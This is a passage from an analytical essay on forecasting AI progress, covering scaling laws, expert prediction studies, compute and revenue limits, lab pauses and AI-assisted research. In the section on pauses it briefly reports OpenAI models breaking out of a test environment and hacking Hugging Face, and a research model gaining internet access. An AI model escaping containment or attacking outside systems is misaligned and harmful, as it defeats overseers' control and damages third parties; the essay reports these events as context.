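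Experts have also been poor at picking the methods that would matter. In a poll from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, most of them AI researchers, which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, and let them choose several. Artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40 percent, behind cognitive science and two other approaches modeled on the mind or brain. Large datasets got 36 percent. Since then, nearly all of the progress toward general systems has come from neural networks that are large and trained on large datasets. Human-level machines don't exist yet, so the approaches that ranked higher could still prove necessary. About a third of respondents chose methods that were "currently completely unknown", which may have been the best answer if it covers the Transformer, invented in 2017.

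When experts disagree this sharply, a layperson who trusts one at random will do worse on average than one who admits ignorance. Suppose half the experts give a 90 percent chance that known methods will suffice and the other half give 10 percent. Whatever happens, half will have a Brier score of 0.01 and half a score of 0.81, where lower is better. Trusting a random expert therefore gives an expected score of 0.41, while saying 50 percent gives 0.25. To do better, a layperson would need to know which experts judge feasibility well, and past records help only so much. LeCun was right to defend neural networks for decades while most of the field neglected them, but he was wrong that a language model could not learn from text that pushing a table moves the objects on it.

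## Experiments on researchers' technical predictions

No experiment can yet settle whether known methods will produce general AI, but researchers often make smaller technical predictions that they can check within months. Some are about what a known method will do with more compute, and others about whether an untried method will work. These predictions usually specify a budget, so a shortage of money or chips can't explain a wrong one.

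### Fitting a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it after reading the first three words. A probability of 20 percent gives a loss of 1.61, and 50 percent gives 0.69. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

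For a fixed method, loss usually falls with training compute C along a curve of this form:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, where a sets its size and b sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers train several small models in the same way, measure their losses, and choose the values of E, a and b that fit best. In the invented example below, they have trained the first three models and want to predict the losses of the last two.

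| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.700 | |
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 1.000 |
| 10^22 | 2.200 | 0.500 |
| 10^24 (predicted) | 1.950 | 0.250 |
| 10^26 (predicted) | 1.825 | 0.125 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, so b is about 0.15, a is 1,024 and the floor is 1.7. The prediction is sensitive to slight errors in the small runs. If the third model had scored 2.22 instead of 2.20, the fitted curve would give 1.88 for the largest model instead of 1.825, an error nearly three times as large.

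### How well loss predictions have done

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss on internal code that wasn't in its training data. They fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. The final loss matched their prediction almost exactly. In the invented example, this would be like predicting the last row from the first three.

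An older scaling law was less accurate about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a DeepMind study that trained more than 400 models, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much compute as it had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. The 2020 team had fitted its data well, but it had used the same training schedule for runs of different lengths, which made long runs on more text look less useful than they were.

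The 2022 law had problems too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data in 2024 and found that one of its three published fits didn't match the data well. That fit was also much less certain than its stated margins of error implied. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The practical advice still held.

GPT-4 is also a single case, published by the company that made the prediction. Laboratories have little reason to publicize failed extrapolations, so outsiders don't know the success rate. Predictions from scaling laws depend on the large training run going as well as the small ones, and achieving that is a separate engineering problem.

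### Why a task score is harder to predict

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out. A capability usually requires a model to get many things right at once. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it answers correctly 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token, it answers correctly 11 percent of the time, and at 97 percent, 74 percent of the time. Someone who looks only at correct answers would see the model go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding after a modest improvement in per-token accuracy.

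Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in capability come from this kind of scoring. More than 92 percent of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranks the right choice first. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many digits would need changing, scores improved smoothly with model size. A forecaster can therefore predict the smooth score and convert it to the strict one, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects 95 percent accuracy per token and the true figure is 90 percent, the predicted score on ten-token answers is about 60 percent and the true score is about 35 percent.

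OpenAI used a smooth measure to predict GPT-4's results on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, averaged the logarithms of the model's success rates on the individual problems, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

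They left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their success rate is hard to measure, and without a success rate there is no trend to extend. This seriously limits feasibility judgments, because the capabilities people most want to know about are often ones no current model has.

The report also described a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. Risking $100 for a small chance of winning $5, for example, is a bad decision even if the bet pays off. Larger models had done worse on these questions than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome influenced their answers more. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a low score.

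Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the calculation from loss to score in five model families on twelve benchmarks. The relationship with compute weakened at each step, most importantly when the calculation compared the right answer with the wrong ones. A small model, for example, might give the right answer a probability of 2 percent and each wrong answer 1 percent or less, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the choices. A larger model might give the right answer 4 percent and one wrong answer 5 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 3.2 instead of 3.9, but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong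 answer changes with scale, and a scaling law for loss provides no information about this.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often the relationship holds, using existing results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, closely fit a simple trend. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. For example, which of two training datasets appeared better could depend on the text used to measure loss.

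The 39 percent probably understates how predictable the largest models are. The models behind these results had at most about 7 billion parameters, and many tasks were too hard for them, so their scores on those tasks stayed close to chance. Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained the models, predicted the average error over a selection of the tasks using a twentieth of the compute. Averages are easier to predict than individual tasks, but an average is little help in judging whether AI will be able to do a particular job.

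Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a newer study, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted curves directly from training compute to the logarithm of accuracy, without predicting the loss first, much as OpenAI did for HumanEval, and found that such curves fit several popular benchmarks well. If accuracy were 50 percent at one level of compute and 71 percent with a hundred times more, a curve of this type would give 84 percent after another hundredfold increase and 92 percent after one more.

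This is consistent with the finding that most tasks are unpredictable. The curve works when the amount of training text per parameter stays constant, and popular benchmarks tend to be popular because models make steady progress on them. So downstream prediction works for some tasks under controlled conditions, but forecasters still lack a dependable way to identify those tasks before the large run.

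### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models, again measured on the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

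Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, a sevenfold acceleration.

A standard scaling law predicts the opposite. In the invented example, each hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss by half as much as the one before, so if compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly. To make loss fall seven times faster with the same method, compute has to grow seven times faster in orders of magnitude. A laboratory whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need it to grow ten-million-fold a year, which is not believable. If effective compute for pretraining had only been doubling each year, it would need to grow 128-fold a year. That is still enormous, but the laboratory could perhaps sustain it for a few months if it had both a much larger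 run and a store of unused improvements.

The arithmetic therefore suggests that the old rate was unusually slow, which supports gw's view that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. The dates also fit this view, because the break in the line coincides with a model that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later, and outside estimates are that a very large training run takes three or four months, so there was time to train at least one bigger model.

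The data can't confirm this explanation. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so a graph of loss against time can't refute one. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That version would show whether the 2026 models are further along the old curve or on a new, lower one.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI admits the test data is small. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a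 test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found little sign of that problem in other companies' models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text were closely correlated.

Whatever the explanation, a scaling law fitted to OpenAI's models of 2023 to 2025 would have badly underestimated the company's progress in 2026. The law could still have been correct about the methods behind those models, but its users would have been wrong to assume that the methods, or the rate at which OpenAI could scale them, would stay the same.

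For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better text reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling each year. A scaling law fitted in 2019 includes none of this gain because it holds the recipe and the text constant. The runs used no more than 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, so the gains for large models could be quite different.

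### A loss target and its date

In its post, OpenAI also predicts further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long loss would take to fall to that range from 0.76 at three rates. The middle rate is the average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026. It would be the sensible choice if the recent jump was mostly catching up.

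| Rate at which loss falls | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.042 a year (average since GPT-4) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

People who agree about what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do may therefore disagree by more than two years about when it will exist. Straight lines are a crude way to extrapolate loss, but there isn't enough public data on compute to do better.

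The prediction about capabilities is also vague, since "transformative" could describe almost anything, and the post's history gives little reason to think anyone can be more specific. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He was probably exaggerating, since OpenAI predicted HumanEval scores in 2023, but the mathematics results of 2026 did surprise most people who follow AI.

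Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later and it was far more capable.

Ivanov measured how the relationship between pretraining loss and capability changed across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement (52 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75) came without any improvement in loss. A forecaster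 who predicted loss perfectly for two years but kept using the old relationship between loss and capability would underestimate scores by about 14 points. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Trends in benchmark scores can break too. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, and that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, followed a single linear trend. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Extending the old trend would have predicted WeirdML scores well but underestimated progress on the other three measures, and it isn't obvious how anyone could have known this in advance.

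### Which of two ideas will work better?

Scaling laws let researchers calculate a prediction from measurements. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts predict experimental results without such help. Each question compared two competing ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, from a single conference paper that had tested both on at least three benchmarks. The experts read descriptions of the two ideas with the results removed and guessed which one had won on more benchmarks.

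The study used 25 experts, five for each of five topics in natural language processing, and 45 pairs of ideas. About two thirds of the experts had published on their assigned topic, and the experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is slightly worse than chance.

With so few pairs, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent, which rules out strong skill but not modest skill. Two other figures are weak evidence that the experts knew more than the majority score shows. The experts agreed with the majority answer 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward the majority. Wen and colleagues also calculated an accuracy of 60 percent when counting only the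 most accurate expert on each topic. But they chose those experts after seeing the results, and the best of five coin tossers on nine pairs would get 69 percent on average.

The descriptions contained useful clues about the outcomes, and the experts mostly failed to use them. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The model was right on 64.4 percent of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. Random guessing would do as well as the first result about 4 percent of the time, and practically never as well as the second.

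The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, although they also write that they sampled the pairs by topic. The trained system did noticeably worse on these pairs than on the full set. The experts might have beaten chance on typical pairs.

GPT-4.1 without the training was right only about 52 percent of the time, and other leading models did little better. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25 percent, because the researchers showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. The experts weren't scored this way, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the untrained models'.

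Published papers are also a biased source, because methods that fail often go unpublished. To address this, Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had already compared with an existing method, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. The system was right about 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* has since tried the approach with much smaller models.

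### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished ideas came from a project that also showed how expert opinions change once somebody does the experiment. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than 100 researchers write and review ideas for research on language models. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from people and which from an AI system, rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

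For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one an idea written by either a person or the AI. Each expert spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The AI's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

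If reviewers are harsher on finished papers than on proposals, both groups' scores would fall, but that wouldn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The first reviewers seem to have been impressed by something in the AI's ideas that didn't hold up when the ideas were tested. However, review scores are still opinions, and an experiment can't make an idea less novel. At least some of the fall in the novelty scores must therefore come from the change of reviewers, or from what reviewers learned about earlier work by reading the papers. The sample was also small, with 43 ideas from one field.

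### Measured trends and untried methods

The results above suggest that researchers predict well when they have measured a trend that covers the case, and badly when they have to judge an untried method from its description. This would explain how OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss accurately while experts in the same field could not tell which of two ideas would work.

The distinction is only useful if a forecaster can tell in advance whether a trend applies to the case. Otherwise, any failed extrapolation can be explained afterwards by saying that the trend did not apply. For GPT-4's loss, the method, the data and the measure stayed the same, and the small models already followed a smooth curve. The 2021 extrapolation for MATH did not meet these conditions, because later teams changed both the data and the way models answered. For Hindsight Neglect, a forecaster could not have told from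 the setup that the trend would reverse, so even a measured trend in a task score deserves much less trust than a trend in loss.

The trained system also predicted the results of untried methods fairly well. Its training data included 6,000 results, more than any person could remember in such detail. Experts might improve too if they practiced on a few hundred pairs and saw the answers, but the study didn't test this. Their problem could be a lack of feedback rather than a limit on what anyone can know about a new method.

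The two sets of predictions also differed in effort. OpenAI's came from a team with a stake in the answer and the compute to run small experiments, while the experts judging ideas had nine minutes and a written summary. A fairer comparison would give the experts small-scale results for both ideas and then ask which would win at full scale. But small experiments can also mislead. Davidson gives an invented example in which a new network design saves a tenth of the compute in a small run but makes a large run four times more efficient. A researcher who had seen only the small run might drop the idea.

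More importantly, choosing between two methods is a different task from judging whether a capability is feasible. Suppose ten teams each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach independently has a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 percent. A researcher could correctly predict that somebody will solve the problem without knowing which team will. Researchers may therefore judge feasibility well despite the experts' failure to choose winners, but that failure suggests that their correct judgments don't come from foreseeing which method will succeed.

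The study's format also hid how uncertain the experts were, because they had to choose one idea from each pair and couldn't answer that the chances were even. Experts who privately thought most pairs were close to even were well calibrated, while those who felt sure were not. This matters for feasibility judgments because an expert who knows when a question is open is far more useful than one who always feels sure of the answer.

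Researchers probably misjudge dates partly because they misjudge technical questions in their own field, not only because they know too little about money and hardware. The experts comparing ideas did no better than chance, even though they did not need to forecast investment, chip supply or any company's plans. Their result bears on dates because a date several years ahead depends partly on which new methods succeed.

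## How money, chips and laboratory decisions move the date

The experts who compared research ideas could ignore budgets, but anyone predicting a date several years ahead has to consider them. Investors may lose patience, a town may refuse a data center, or a company may hold back a model it could afford to train. The common view is that factors like these explain why researchers predict dates badly. That is right only if the factors move dates a long way and researchers misjudge them.

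### What slower spending would cost in years

The clearest estimates of how money affects dates use the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extends that trend from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is about eight doublings longer, so on that trend an agent would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029.

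Laboratories' compute grew just as steadily over those years, and it may not keep doing so. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve at a rate set by the compute a laboratory spends on experiments. As the easy improvements run out, the laboratory needs ever more experiments to keep up the same rate. Both parts of effective compute therefore grow in proportion to the laboratory's total research compute, and the forecast reduces to one line, with growth counted in doublings a year:

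future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On that path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent has to succeed 80 percent of the time, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

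A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due one year after that arrives one year late, and one that was due four years after arrives four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, with a similar slope for both families. The gains shrank slightly at the highest levels of compute. Accounting for this lengthened the projected delays, and a one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

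Their most important assumption is that compute, rather than research labor, limits how fast methods improve. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Leaving out human labor changes the result little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and when the calculation includes staff, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. Including AI systems that do research could change the result much more.

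The trend has also steepened. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. If agents have a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, reaching a working month would take 3.4 more doublings, or two years at the old pace and one at the new. At the new pace, agents would get there before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so the slowdown wouldn't delay them. How much a slump in investment matters therefore depends on how far away the capability is when the slump begins, which is partly a technical question.

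According to the same post, some people inside laboratories used to hold forecasts for AGI with two peaks. Companies would either reach it during the rapid build-up of chips or have to wait much longer, because continuing the build-up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The post describes this view as a bit overstated but basically sound. The median date, which is the usual headline figure, is very unstable in such a forecast. If a forecaster puts 51 percent of the probability before 2030 and the rest after 2040, the median is before 2030, but moving two percentage points to the later period pushes it past 2040.

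### Buying chips on a forecast

Companies decide how much to spend by forecasting AI, so forecasters can't treat spending as an outside force. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2026 that it takes one to two years to build and reserve a data center, so a company has to order compute for revenue it doesn't yet have. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2027. But Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if he bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on Earth" could save the company.

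Errors in the annual growth rate compound. Starting from $10 billion in 2025, fivefold annual growth gives $250 billion in 2027, a quarter of the $1 trillion that tenfold growth gives. If tenfold growth starts a year late, the 2027 figure is $100 billion.

Suppose two laboratories have the same methods, but one plans for tenfold revenue growth and the other for fivefold. If each spends what it expects to earn, the second buys a quarter as much compute. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the second laboratory ends up roughly a year behind. Its more cautious forecast has helped to make itself true, and an optimistic forecast can do the same as long as investors believe it.

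Buying far too much computing power may put a laboratory out of business, which is worse than the customers and time it would lose by buying too little. A sensible laboratory will therefore buy less than its best guess about revenue would justify. Forecasters who assume that companies spend in line with their leaders' expectations for the technology will tend to predict dates that are too early.

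Amodei's account is good evidence for the common view's explanation, although he is an executive who raises money and was assessing his own foresight. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He said he could not predict revenue, because the money could take years to come in even after a technical breakthrough.

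Revenue is hard to extrapolate even for the industry as a whole. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company speeds up. Someone who extended the industry's 2024 growth rate would have badly underestimated 2026 revenue, and could not have foreseen the error from developments in machine learning.

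### Chips, power and local votes

Even a company with unlimited money needs chips and the electricity to run them. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered limits on electric power, chip manufacturing and training data, as well as the unavoidable delays as signals pass through a very large computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

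Power and chips were the tightest limits. Chip production depends on advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and on the supply of that memory. According to The Decoder's summary of the analysis, a training run using one local power supply could probably draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while one spread over several regions could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. A later report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI put the capacity of all AI data centers in the United States at about 5 gigawatts, split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users.

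The top of the range for a distributed run is about 22 times the bottom, but at fourfold annual growth in compute, that gap is only a little over two years of progress. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by enough to move a long-range date much further.

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again judged that existing trends could continue to 2030. It listed the most credible reasons for a departure from them: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over a substantial part of research. Only the last is mainly a machine learning question.

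So far, supply has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to You's figure for chip sales. At that rate, if a training run used a tenth of the world's AI compute today and its successors grew fourfold a year, a single run would need all of it in a little over five years. Chips would run short well before that, since companies also need them to run agents for their customers, and capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold over the year.

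Local opposition to data centers is a newer obstacle, and scaling laws do not account for it. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes probably affect dates less than news coverage suggests. A company that loses in one town keeps its chips and can build in another county or country. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, local opposition that kept a tenth of the world's capacity out of service would set the industry back about six weeks. To delay a capability by years, opposition would have to close off most suitable sites or become national policy. Few researchers would have thought to forecast town referendums, but that omission alone would have made their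 dates only slightly less accurate.

### What a pause delays

Laboratories can also choose to go more slowly than their budgets allow. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

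OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely, which adds roughly 20 percent to the compute that monitored work requires. A laboratory that monitored all its work this way would lose a sixth of its useful compute, equal to about ten weeks of growth in supply at the current rate. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so it loses less.

A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that this time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Late that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

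These decisions affect different dates.

| Decision | Feasibility date | Arrival date | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone a large training run | Little or no change | Later | Later |
| Stop research experiments | Later, if they would have led to better methods | Later | Later |
| Shelve a finished model | No change | No change | Later |
| Release to selected partners first | No change | No change | Later for everyone else |

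GPT-6.1 Astra existed in September 2026, although the public never got to use it. A researcher who had predicted a model with its abilities for that month would have been right about the date, but a grader who counted only public releases would have marked the forecast as late or wrong.

Release decisions can hide a change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. Researchers outside the company could not have seen this, however well they understood machine learning.

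The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so they can't explain an error of several years. Even a much longer pause at one company would delay a capability only until a rival achieved it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. A coordinated halt, by contrast, could last as long as governments enforced it. According to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

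A forecast that a dangerous capability is near can also help to delay it. OpenAI cited rapid progress in its own research as one reason for slowing down, and the employees argued in their letter that companies were close to fully automating AI research. If a slowdown makes the capability arrive late, the forecast will look wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened without it.

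### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. This could make every earlier estimate of the pace of AI progress out of date, and the leading laboratories have given different accounts of how much that pace has changed so far.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. But its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate was only 1.4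 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Google DeepMind had given a very different account in October. The company saw no significant speedup even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. By late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

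Both laboratories could be describing their own situation correctly. If writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project, an AI that writes it instantly speeds the project up by only a quarter. Any further speedup depends on whether AI can also choose experiments, find out why they failed and decide what to try next. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show that DeepMind's situation had changed within weeks. A major factor in progress doesn't necessarily accelerate it, and a faster release schedule isn't a measure of capability.

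Doubling the pace of progress would take far more than a doubling of research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers need compute as well as labor to test their ideas, and if the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the required labor speedup to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but such self-reports are a weak check because people who enjoy a tool may overrate it.

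An increase of that size would undermine the assumption behind the long delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated. In the version of their calculation that includes staff, a tenfold rise in research labor over one year would at least roughly offset a halving of compute growth in that year. A slump in investment might then do little to slow progress for a while.

If AI's own work determines the pace of progress, timing becomes a more technical question. Researchers are better placed than economists to judge whether a model can design a useful experiment. But chips still limit how many experiments anyone can run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, so some of the speedup must come from the extra chips. He uses a formula in which software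 progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. When labor and compute grow at the same rate, compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain. Dividing METR's 80 percent the same way would leave 44 percent for AI itself, consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was the original cause, but the speedup would still stop if the company couldn't afford the chips. A technical judgment about what AI can do in research therefore isn't enough to predict the pace.

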